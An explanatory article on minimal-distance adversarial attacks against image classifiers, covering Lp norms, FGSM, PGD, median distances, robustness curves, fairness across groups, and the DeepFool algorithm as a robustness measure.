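# Minimal-distance adversarial attacks as measures of model robustness: DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, Boundary and Pointwise

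## Adversarial examples, distance and what an attacker can see

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a procedure for finding a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Such attacks are a security concern, but they can also measure robustness. If an attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, then the larger that change is, the more robust the model is in this limited sense. Researchers run the attack on many test images and report the median size of the changes, or distance, as the model's robustness. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack use the model's derivatives to guide the search, while the Boundary and Pointwise attacks use only the labels the model outputs. The four attacks can give distances that differ several-fold on the same model, so anyone reading such a figure has to know what the attack was minimising and what information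 guided it.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

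A network might give an image of a handwritten 3 a logit of 4.0 for "3", 3.1 for "8" and less for every other class. It labels the image a 3, with a gap of 0.9 between the top two logits. An attack that aims at "8" has to close that gap. It searches for the nearest point just across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows in which direction to change the image. The loss is a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives derivatives with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

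### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could find a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. Random noise was surprisingly ineffective by comparison. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 produced an error every time, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. Attacks on simpler classifiers are older; Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point to earlier work on spam filters.

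Those digits came from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Most experiments in this literature use MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink. A person can therefore still read a digit after changes that would ruin a photograph, so a distance that counts as small on MNIST may be very large on ImageNet.

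An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular wrong class chosen in advance, such as "8". The smallest untargeted change to an image is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so the targeted distance can never be shorter than the untargeted distance if both are true minima. The targeted distance also depends on which class is chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

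If the network already mislabels the clean image, no change is needed and the distance is zero. Some papers count these images and others leave them out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that still others compare the new label with the network's original prediction rather than the true label.

### The size of a change

"Smallest" needs a ruler, and the usual rulers are the Lp norms. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry per pixel value.

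- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

If three pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, L0 is 3, L2 is the square root of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01, or about 0.71, and L∞ is 0.5. If all 784 pixels change by 0.05 instead, L0 is 784, L2 is 1.4 and L∞ is 0.05.

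| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.05 each | 784 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The three-pixel change is smaller in L0 and L2 but ten times larger in L∞. Both orderings are valid, so a distance is close to meaningless without its norm. Conversions between norms also depend on the size of the image. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025), for example, an L∞ limit of 3/255 (about one per cent of the brightness range) on a 224×224 colour image permits an L2 length of about 4.6, which the paper rounds to 5.

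Papers also calculate the same distance in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in L0 even if all three of its colour values change, while other attacks count each value separately. For L2, some papers report the plain length, and others average the squared changes over all pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues used the root of the mean squared change, which gives 0.026 for the three-pixel change above. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used the mean squared change without the root, which gives 0.00065 for the same change.

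No Lp norm matches human perception well, and nobody in this literature seems to claim otherwise. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance without a visible difference. The argument for using these norms is that they are exact. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails under small Lp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although success under Lp changes doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. This is an unproven judgement, but it is why a short distance is more informative than a long one.

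### Two ways to pose the problem

Let x be the image, y its correct class, C(x) the class the model predicts and d the number of pixel values. The minimum-norm problem is:

> minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. Without it, an attack could produce an invalid image, such as one with a pixel brighter than white, and the measured distance could be too short. For a targeted attack on class t, the middle condition becomes C(x + δ) = t.

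The fixed-budget problem starts from the other end. It sets a limit ε on the size of the change and looks for the worst that can happen within it, where L is the loss:

> maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

If the model misclassifies the resulting image, it has failed on x at budget ε. Its robust accuracy at that budget is the share of images on which it does not fail. The loss is an imperfect proxy for misclassification, because with many classes the point of highest loss may still get the right label while another point nearby does not.

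An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would also answer the fixed-budget question for every ε. If the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at distance 1.3, no attack with a budget below 1.3 can succeed on that image. Conversely, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used fixed-budget attacks to measure distance by searching for the smallest ε at which each one succeeds. In practice, researchers cannot solve either problem exactly for a large network, so every attack is an approximation.

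Most current tests use a fixed budget. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence at one chosen ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues for returning to minimum-norm attacks, partly because two models can swap ranks when ε changes.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Two fixed-budget attacks come up everywhere. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in which every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

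> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A targeted version subtracts the step instead and uses the loss for the target class. The handwritten 3 can show why such a crude step works, if we assume that the gap of 0.9 between the two logits is a linear function of the 784 pixels, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.1. Moving each pixel by 0.05 in the harmful direction then shrinks the gap by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 3.9, because the contributions all add. This is about four times what is needed to close it. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is only 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for this to happen, and on MNIST with ε = 0.25 the method raised the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9%.

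FGSM is a poor measure of distance, though. In the linear example, a step of less than 0.012 per pixel would have been enough, and Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors designed it for speed and not for minimal changes. Brendel and colleagues used it to measure distance by looking for the smallest step that works, but the direction is still the one computed at the starting point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), is essentially the same attack, but people tend to say PGD when the search starts at a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry,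 Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other gradient methods would not do much better, but acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated points with higher loss.

Adversarial training makes models harder to attack by using an attack to produce adversarial versions of the current images at each training step and teaching the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the network's weights, the largest loss that an allowed change can cause. An early version with FGSM cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Dong and colleagues found adversarially trained models the most robust of the 16 defences they compared, and *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and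 a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) still describes the method as the most prominent approach. Many of the models on which people measure adversarial distances have therefore been trained this way, typically against one norm. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model hardened against faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker when only a few pixels change.

### What an attack proves

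Suppose an attack on one image returns an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 1.3. Anyone can verify the result by running the model on the example and measuring its distance from the original image. This makes 1.3 an upper bound on the minimal distance, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If another attack finds an example at 0.9, the bound drops to 0.9. If a third attack finds nothing, the bound stays at 0.9, because a failed search is not evidence that no closer example exists unless the search is known to be thorough.

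A lower bound requires a proof that no image within a given distance of the original changes the label. If a proof rules out every image within 0.4 and an attack has found one at 0.9, the true distance lies between 0.4 and 0.9. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner described such proofs as much harder to carry out than attacks, and noted that every attempt so far had needed approximations. Three years later, Dong and colleagues cited certified defences, which come with a proof of this kind, that worked on ImageNet.

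An attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but never less robust, provided the reported example is valid and the distance is computed correctly. The same is true of the median distance, because if none of the distances is too short, the median isn't either. It is also true of robust accuracy under a fixed budget. The 17.9% error after adversarial training was measured with one weak attack, and a stronger attack at the same budget could have raised that figure but not lowered it.

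### What information an attack uses

How close an attack gets to the true minimum distance depends a good deal on what information the attacker can get from the model. Brendel and colleagues classify attacks by that information.

| Class | What the attack uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (white-box) | The model's derivatives with respect to its input | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner |
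| Score-based | Logits or probabilities, but no derivatives | ZOO, which estimates the gradient numerically |
| Transfer-based | Training data, from which to build a substitute model | Any gradient-based attack, run on the substitute |
| Decision-based | The predicted label alone | Boundary, Pointwise |

Score-based attacks can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. This takes hundreds of queries for an MNIST image and about 150,000 for a 224×224 colour image, whereas a single backward pass through the model computes the gradient directly.

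Transfer-based attacks work because different networks often misclassify the same images. When Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial examples made for one small MNIST network to another, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them, while larger random noise caused no errors. But an example built on a substitute model is optimized against the substitute's decision boundary, so its distance from the original image is usually a loose upper bound on the distance to the target model's boundary.

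A decision-based attack has the least information available. If a step leaves the label unchanged, the model's output doesn't show whether the image moved closer to the boundary or further away. "Black-box" is a common name for this class, but many authors also use it for score-based and transfer-based attacks.

These classes describe different opponents in a security test, but someone measuring robustness normally has the whole model and can use attacks from any class. The minimal distance depends only on the model, the image and the norm, not on what the attack is allowed to use. The attack with the most information often comes closest to it. An exception is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though the decision boundary is no farther from the image. On such a model, an attack that ignores gradients can return a shorter distance, which is a better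 measurement because it is closer to the true minimum.

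## What the median minimal adversarial distance measures

A median L2 distance of 1.3 means that the attack found an adversarial example at distance 1.3 or less for half of the test images. Two models with the same median can still differ a lot in how many images lie very close to the decision boundary.

### Misclassified images and failed attacks

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, kept misclassified images in the list with a distance of 0 and counted a failed attack as infinity. Take nine images with these L2 distances:

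> 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1, ∞

The model mislabels one clean image and the attack fails on another. The median is the fifth value, 1.3.

Leaving out the failed attack would lower the median to 1.2, halfway between 1.1 and 1.3. This can make a model look less robust than it is, which a valid attack otherwise never does. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to the ninth image is at distance 2.5 and the other eight distances are exact. The true median is then 1.3, so the reported 1.2 is too low. Recording the failure as infinity avoids this error because infinity is never below the true distance. Recording it as 28, the largest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images, would give the same median.

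The median becomes infinite only when the attack fails on more than half of the images. This happened with a one-step L2 attack when Schott and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. Their full set of L2 attacks found a median of 1.4 on the same network, so an infinite median reflects the limits of the attack used.

Leaving out the misclassified image moves the median the other way, to 1.45. If misclassified images are included as zeros, the median depends on clean accuracy, sometimes heavily. One of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested labelled only 49.0% of the clean images correctly, so its median distance is 0 under any attack, even if the images it classifies correctly are all far from the boundary. If the zeros are left out, however, misclassifying difficult images could raise a model's median. The zeros should probably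 be included when comparing whole models and left out when studying the boundary itself.

### The robustness curve

With N images, and dᵢ the smallest distance found for image i, robust accuracy at budget ε is

> ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N

The robustness curve shows the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under perturbations of size up to ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed the name but plots the share of errors, so its curve rises with ε instead of falling. The paper also defines a margin curve, which counts any change from the model's own prediction and so ignores errors on clean images. One run of a minimum-norm attack is enough to draw the whole robustness curve, because the share at each ε can be counted from the distances the attack finds.

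For the nine images, the curve starts at 8/9, because the model mislabels one of them before any attack, and it drops by 1/9 at each distance in the list. It crosses 50% at the median, 1.3, where it falls from 5/9 to 4/9. At a budget of 1.5, robust accuracy is still 4/9, since four distances (1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and infinity) are larger than 1.5.

Published figures are consistent with this relationship. Dong and colleagues found a median L∞ distance of 0.030 with the BIM attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 8/255 (0.031). Because the budget is slightly larger than the median, the accuracy has to be slightly below half.

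The mean distance also has a place on this plot, as the area under the curve. Each image contributes a horizontal strip 1/N high and dᵢ long, so the total area is

> (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

In the example the last strip never ends, and the mean is infinite.

### Two models with the same median

Call the model in the example A, and suppose the same attack on model B gives these distances:

> 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.3, 2.4, 2.8, 3.5, 4.0

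| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Third-smallest distance | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| Robust accuracy at 1.5 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Robust accuracy at 2.2 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Mean distance | infinite | 1.6 |

The two models have the same clean accuracy, the same median and the same robust accuracy at 1.5. But a change of length 0.2, which is tiny for an MNIST digit, can fool B on three images it otherwise gets right, while it can't fool A on any. At distances beyond the median, B does better.

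Which model is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants to get any one picture from a large collection past a filter will pick the one closest to the boundary, so only the smallest distances matter, and B is clearly worse. The median is the wrong statistic for this case because it stays at 1.3 however close to the boundary the nearest pictures lie. The typical distance is more relevant if the attacker has to alter one particular picture and can't choose which. An attacker who can make changes of length 5 can get almost any picture misclassified by either model.

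### Mean, threshold or whole curve

The mean reflects the size of every distance, which is an advantage when all of them are finite. Schott and colleagues reported a mean for their certified lower bounds, which are always finite, and got 0.690 in L2 for their own classifier. The DeepFool paper also reported a mean, after dividing each distance by the norm of the image. But if an attack fails on even one image, the mean is infinite, and any finite value depends on how the failure is handled. For model A, dropping the failure gives a mean of 1.3, and replacing it with 28 gives 4.3. Even without failures, a few very large distances can raise the mean while the model remains fragile on most images.

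Averaging the reciprocals of the distances has the opposite bias, because the nearest images dominate the average. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) defines an "attackability score" as one divided by the minimal distance, for classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the class from them. On the eight images that each model gets right, the average score is about 0.84 for A and 3.4 for B. A failed attack adds zero to the sum, but a misclassified image adds a hundred million, because its distance is zero and the definition adds 10⁻⁸ to the distance to avoid dividing by zero. The paper also gives the median, the interquartile range and the 95th percentile of the scores. Since the score falls as the distance grows, its 95th percentile corresponds to the 5th percentile of distance, which is much closer to the quantity relevant to the security argument.

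Robust accuracy at one threshold is the right measure when there is reason to think that an attacker can change no pixel by more than a given amount, such as 8/255. It gives the share of images that survive such changes, which neither the mean nor the median distance does. Usually, though, there is no such reason for choosing a particular threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no stated grounds for the thresholds that had become standard. They found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent machine-learning conferences, 12 gave results for a single threshold and only five examined a wide range.

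The choice of threshold can decide the ranking. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, all with the same architecture but trained in different ways. In terms of robust accuracy under L∞ changes, their results were:

| Training method | At 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
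| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. The medians would not settle which method is most robust either, because for the top three methods at 1/255 the curve crosses 50% somewhere between 1/255 and 4/255, and a median in that range doesn't show how differently the networks behave at 8/255.

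Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite sets of perturbation budgets with no member in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Their construction places points on a line at staggered distances from each classifier's single decision boundary, so that the classifiers alternate in making new errors as the budget grows. The proof doesn't show how common such reversals are, but they do occur in practice. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more robust than PGD training on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. More recently, Scionis and colleagues varied the budget around the value that RobustBench uses, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

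A fixed threshold also gives developers a target, and a training method can push the boundary just past it for most images and no further. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in networks trained for an L∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, where the curve changes slope at about 0.1. Schott and colleagues preferred the median partly because it needs no threshold, after two of their MNIST models swapped ranks between the two measures. Their point is fair, but the median also depends on an arbitrary choice. It gives the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, rather than the accuracy at a fixed budget, and users have no inherent reason to care about that level of failure in particular.

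Risse and colleagues, Dong and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues all recommend the whole curve, which avoids both choices. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, add that a median doesn't show whether the attack succeeds at larger budgets, which would help to tell a broken attack from a robust model. The main drawback of a curve is computing time, since every image needs a strong attack that looks for the smallest change, but anyone who reports a median has already run those attacks.

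Two curves that cross don't give a clear ranking of their models. Scionis and colleagues try to provide one with their Defense Optimality Index. At each budget they take the highest robust accuracy that any model in a pool achieves, then measure how far a given model's curve falls below this frontier over the whole range of budgets. This avoids choosing a single ε, but it still requires deciding how much weight to give gaps at large budgets relative to gaps at small ones. The score also depends on which other models are in the pool. For most purposes it would be better to report the median with the 5th and 25th percentiles, which come from the same list of distances and would distinguish A from B.

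### Sampling error

The median distance in a sample of images only estimates the median over all the images the sample represents. With 250 images, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 110th-smallest distance to the 141st, or from the 44th percentile of the sample to the 56th. With 1,000 images, it runs from the 469th to the 532nd, or from the 47th percentile to the 53rd. These ranks hold for any continuous distribution of distances. Failed attacks cause no problem as long as they fall outside the middle ranks.

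How wide the interval is in units of distance depends on how tightly the distances cluster around the median. For a large sample, the standard error is approximately

> 1 / (2 f(m) √n)

where n is the number of images and f(m) is the density of distances at the median m. If the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 around a median of 1.3, the 95% interval is about 1.3 ± 0.09 with 250 images and 1.3 ± 0.05 with 1,000. A difference of 0.1 between two models, each measured on its own 250 images, could then easily be chance. Running both models on the same images usually helps, because images that are easy to attack on one model tend to be easy on the other.

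The interval for the median can be very wide for a model like B. Suppose that a large population of images has B's distances in the same proportions, with 4/9 of them at 0.2 or less, 1/9 at 1.3 and 4/9 at 2.4 or more. In a typical sample of 250, the 110th value is 0.2 and the 141st is 2.4, so the interval between them covers almost all the distances of interest. In a sample of 1,000, both ends of the interval normally fall at 1.3. A small change in the sample can move the median of such a model a long way because few images lie near it.

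Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. With 10,000 images, the confidence interval for the median runs from the 49th percentile to the 51st, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem. A weak attack that overstates every distance by 50% will overstate the median by 50% however many images are used, and the narrow interval will be around the wrong value.

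The result may also depend on the kind of image from which the attack starts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the distance to the region that a model labels "truck" from natural images and from random noise. The two distances are strongly correlated across models, and the distance from natural images is slightly shorter. This suggests that comparisons between models may depend less on the choice of images than one might expect, though these are distances to a single class rather than to the nearest wrong class.

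### Different norms

A fixed factor converts a median L2 distance into a median L∞ distance for a linear classifier, but not for neural networks. Göpfert and colleagues show that the distance to a linear boundary is the gap between the two class scores divided by the Euclidean length of the weights for L2, or by the sum of their absolute values for L∞. In the linear example with 784 weights of plus or minus 0.1 and a gap of 0.9, the L2 distance is 0.9/2.8, or 0.32, and the L∞ distance is 0.9/78.4, or 0.0115. The ratio is 28 for every image, as long as the valid pixel range doesn't interfere, so changing the norm only stretches the robustness curve.

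With a curved boundary, the ratio of L2 to L∞ distance varies from image to image. Göpfert and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with a parabolic boundary, where every data point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary. The L2 curve therefore falls from one to zero in a single step, while the L∞ curve falls in several. For MNIST, the norms guarantee only that an image's L2 distance is between 1 and 28 times its L∞ distance, so a true L∞ median of 0.34 is compatible with any L2 median from 0.34 to 9.5.

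Whether one network is more robust than another can depend on the norm. Schott and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained using L∞ changes. The trained network's median L∞ distance was about four times as large (0.34 against 0.08), but its median L2 distance was only slightly larger (1.4 against 1.1). In L0 it did worse, with a median distance of 4 pixels against 9 for the ordinary network.

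Even within one norm, the minimal distance describes only the nearest point on the decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the distance along a series of other directions for each image, and finds that it increases smoothly from one direction to the next, fastest over the first few. On an adversarially trained network, the distances vary less between directions. The shortest distance therefore doesn't seem to be an outlier, but two models with the same shortest distance can differ in how quickly the distance increases over the other directions.

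### Distance and perception

According to Göpfert and colleagues, norms fit human vision badly partly because they give the same change the same size on every picture, even though whether a person notices the change depends on the picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, illustrate the mismatch with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, but random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible.

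A better distance measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could correctly label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### When a larger distance is worse

A large enough change can turn an image of a 3 into a 5, and a model that still answers "3" is then wrong. But the minimal adversarial distance is defined by comparing the prediction with the original image's label, so a model that correctly switches to "5" counts as fooled, and one that still answers "3" gets a longer distance. The ideal distance for an image is therefore the distance to the nearest image that really belongs to another class, and any distance beyond that is due to the model's error.

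Distances between images in a dataset give a rough idea of this limit. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, which ranges from 3.03 to 10.18 in L2 on MNIST. If a model labels that neighbour correctly, the neighbour is an adversarial example for the original image, so the minimal distance can't be longer. In L∞ the smallest distance between classes is 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a dataset of German traffic signs, so full robustness at a budget that is modest on one dataset can be impossible on another. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses the same idea to plot a lower bound on adversarial risk against the budget for 200 MNIST images. In L∞ the bound rises in steps because the distances between images cluster around certain values.

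The work of Tramèr and colleagues casts doubt on the conclusion Risse and colleagues drew from their figures, that L∞ robustness of 0.3 is reasonable to expect on MNIST. A dataset contains only a small sample of possible digits, so the nearest image that a person would assign to another class is usually not in it. To find closer images, Tramèr and colleagues took images of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly to line them up with the original, and kept the closest match. For L0 they then discarded every cluster of changed pixels that wasn't needed. One of them also edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results mixed with ordinary digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new label.

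In L0, 55 of 100 changed images passed this test, with a median of 25 pixels changed. In L∞, the automated method succeeded on 21% of images with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4, while hand editing succeeded on 88% at 0.4. A person with an image editor can therefore turn most MNIST digits into other digits within the 0.4 limit, where researchers still counted an unchanged prediction as a success.

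Schott and colleagues reported a median L0 distance of 36 pixels for a version of their classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. This is more than the 25 pixels that were typically enough to change what people saw. When Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on the successful L0 images, its output matched the new human label 47% of the time, compared with 80% for an undefended network. On the L∞ images at 0.4, it matched 8% of the time, compared with 51% for the undefended network.

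A proof of robustness doesn't protect against this problem. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% under L∞ changes of 0.4. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that alter the label people give. On their 100 automated examples at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels on only 12%.

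How far this undermines the median depends on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. On CIFAR-10, they cite L∞ changes of 25/255, or 0.098, that reliably mislead human labellers. Dong and colleagues' best median on CIFAR-10 with BIM was 0.037, so in that range a larger distance was still an improvement on the whole. It may still have a drawback, because on MNIST even networks trained to resist L∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the images whose true label had changed.

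Schott and colleagues proposed looking at the adversarial examples themselves, and took it as a good sign that many of those for their classifier resembled something halfway between two digits. This check is sensible because it tests whether the boundary is in the right place as well as whether it is far away. It isn't sufficient, because their classifier without the black-and-white step agreed with people on 58% of the L0 images, which was also less often than the undefended network did.

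### Comparing groups of images

A median over a whole test set can also hide differences between groups of images. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, say a model has robustness bias if the images of one group lie significantly closer to its decision boundary, or farther from it, than the rest. A model can be equally accurate on two groups of people and still be much easier to fool on one of them. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 0.5 altered a network's age estimate for a photograph of a Black woman but not for one of a white man.

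For each group they draw a robustness curve, which gives, at each distance τ, the share of the group's images that the model labels correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary. They prefer this share to an average distance, arguing that it shows how many images are safe from an attacker. But to avoid choosing τ, they compare the areas under the curves, and each area equals the group's mean distance with misclassified images counted as zero. Their summary score is therefore closer to an average than their argument suggests, and a few very distant images can affect it.

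Attacks give only upper bounds on these distances, so Nanda and colleagues checked them on a linear classifier, where they could calculate the distances directly. They used 151 groups, defined by class, gender or ethnicity, from five image collections. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack each correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, or 83%. On five larger networks the true distances are unknown, but the two attacks agreed in 94% of 755 comparisons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both attacks follow gradients and could fail in the same way. If an attack overestimates the distances more for one group than for another, the results will show a bias that isn't in the model.

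They therefore also used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image and gives a distance within which, with high probability, the averaged answer can't change. This distance is a lower bound, so it can underestimate the true minimal distance, whereas attacks can overestimate it. By this measure, faces labelled Black and faces aged 40 to 60 were less robust on all the fully trained networks, while faces labelled Asian and those of children under 15 tended to be more robust. On the linear classifier, however, smoothing agreed with the direct calculation about which groups were more robust in only 101 of the 151 cases. This may be partly because the lower bound applies to the averaged network rather than the network under test.

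## DeepFool: stepping to a linear approximation of the boundary

For a linear classifier, a single division gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses that formula to attack neural networks. The attack treats the network as linear near the current image, moves the image to the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It needs only a few steps and has almost nothing to tune, so people still use it to measure robustness. *QShield* (2026) calls it a valuable tool for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability. But the distances it finds are often well above the minimum, and later attacks based on the same idea find much shorter ones.

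### A flat boundary

Take two classes and a classifier that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The decision boundary is the hyperplane where f is zero. The value of f changes fastest along w, by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of L2 distance, so the shortest way to the boundary is straight along w, perpendicular to the hyperplane:

> r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

With more classes, the prediction changes as soon as any other class catches up with the leader. Let y be the predicted class, and let wₖ now stand for the gradient of class k's score minus the gradient of y's score. Each rival class has its own hyperplane, and the minimal distance is the distance to the nearest one:

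> min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − fₖ(x)) / ‖wₖ‖₂

Suppose class A's score is 2.0 below the top class's and its gradient difference has norm 4, while class B's score is only 1.2 below but its gradient difference has norm 1.5. The distance to A's hyperplane is 2.0/4 = 0.5, and the distance to B's is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. DeepFool therefore steps towards A, although B has the higher score. An attack that always stepped towards the class with the second-highest score would have to move 60% further.

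### A curved boundary

On a neural network the gradients change from point to point, so the formula is only approximate and DeepFool has to apply it repeatedly:

1. Compute all the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For each rival class, divide the score gap by the norm of the gradient difference.
3. Take the class l with the smallest ratio and add the step (gap / ‖wₗ‖₂²) · wₗ to the image.
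4. If the predicted class is still the same, go back to the first step.

The steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 at the end.

In the example, the first step is 0.125 times A's gradient difference, so its length is 0.5. If the network were linear, A's score would now equal the leading class's. In a nonlinear network, A might still trail by 0.3, and the norm of the gradient difference might have fallen to 3. If A is still the nearest class, the second step then has length 0.1. If that step points the same way as the first and the label changes, the total distance is 0.6, or 0.612 with the overshoot. If it points another way, the total is shorter, because the distance is measured in a straight line from the original image to the end point.

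With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method applied to a function of many variables. It finds a zero of the function, but not necessarily the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their algorithm greedy and said it was not guaranteed to find the smallest change, though they believed its results were good approximations of it.

The same derivation works for other norms. For L∞, DeepFool divides the gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction that shrinks the gap. On a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM moves the pixels in the same directions, but by an ε the user chooses.

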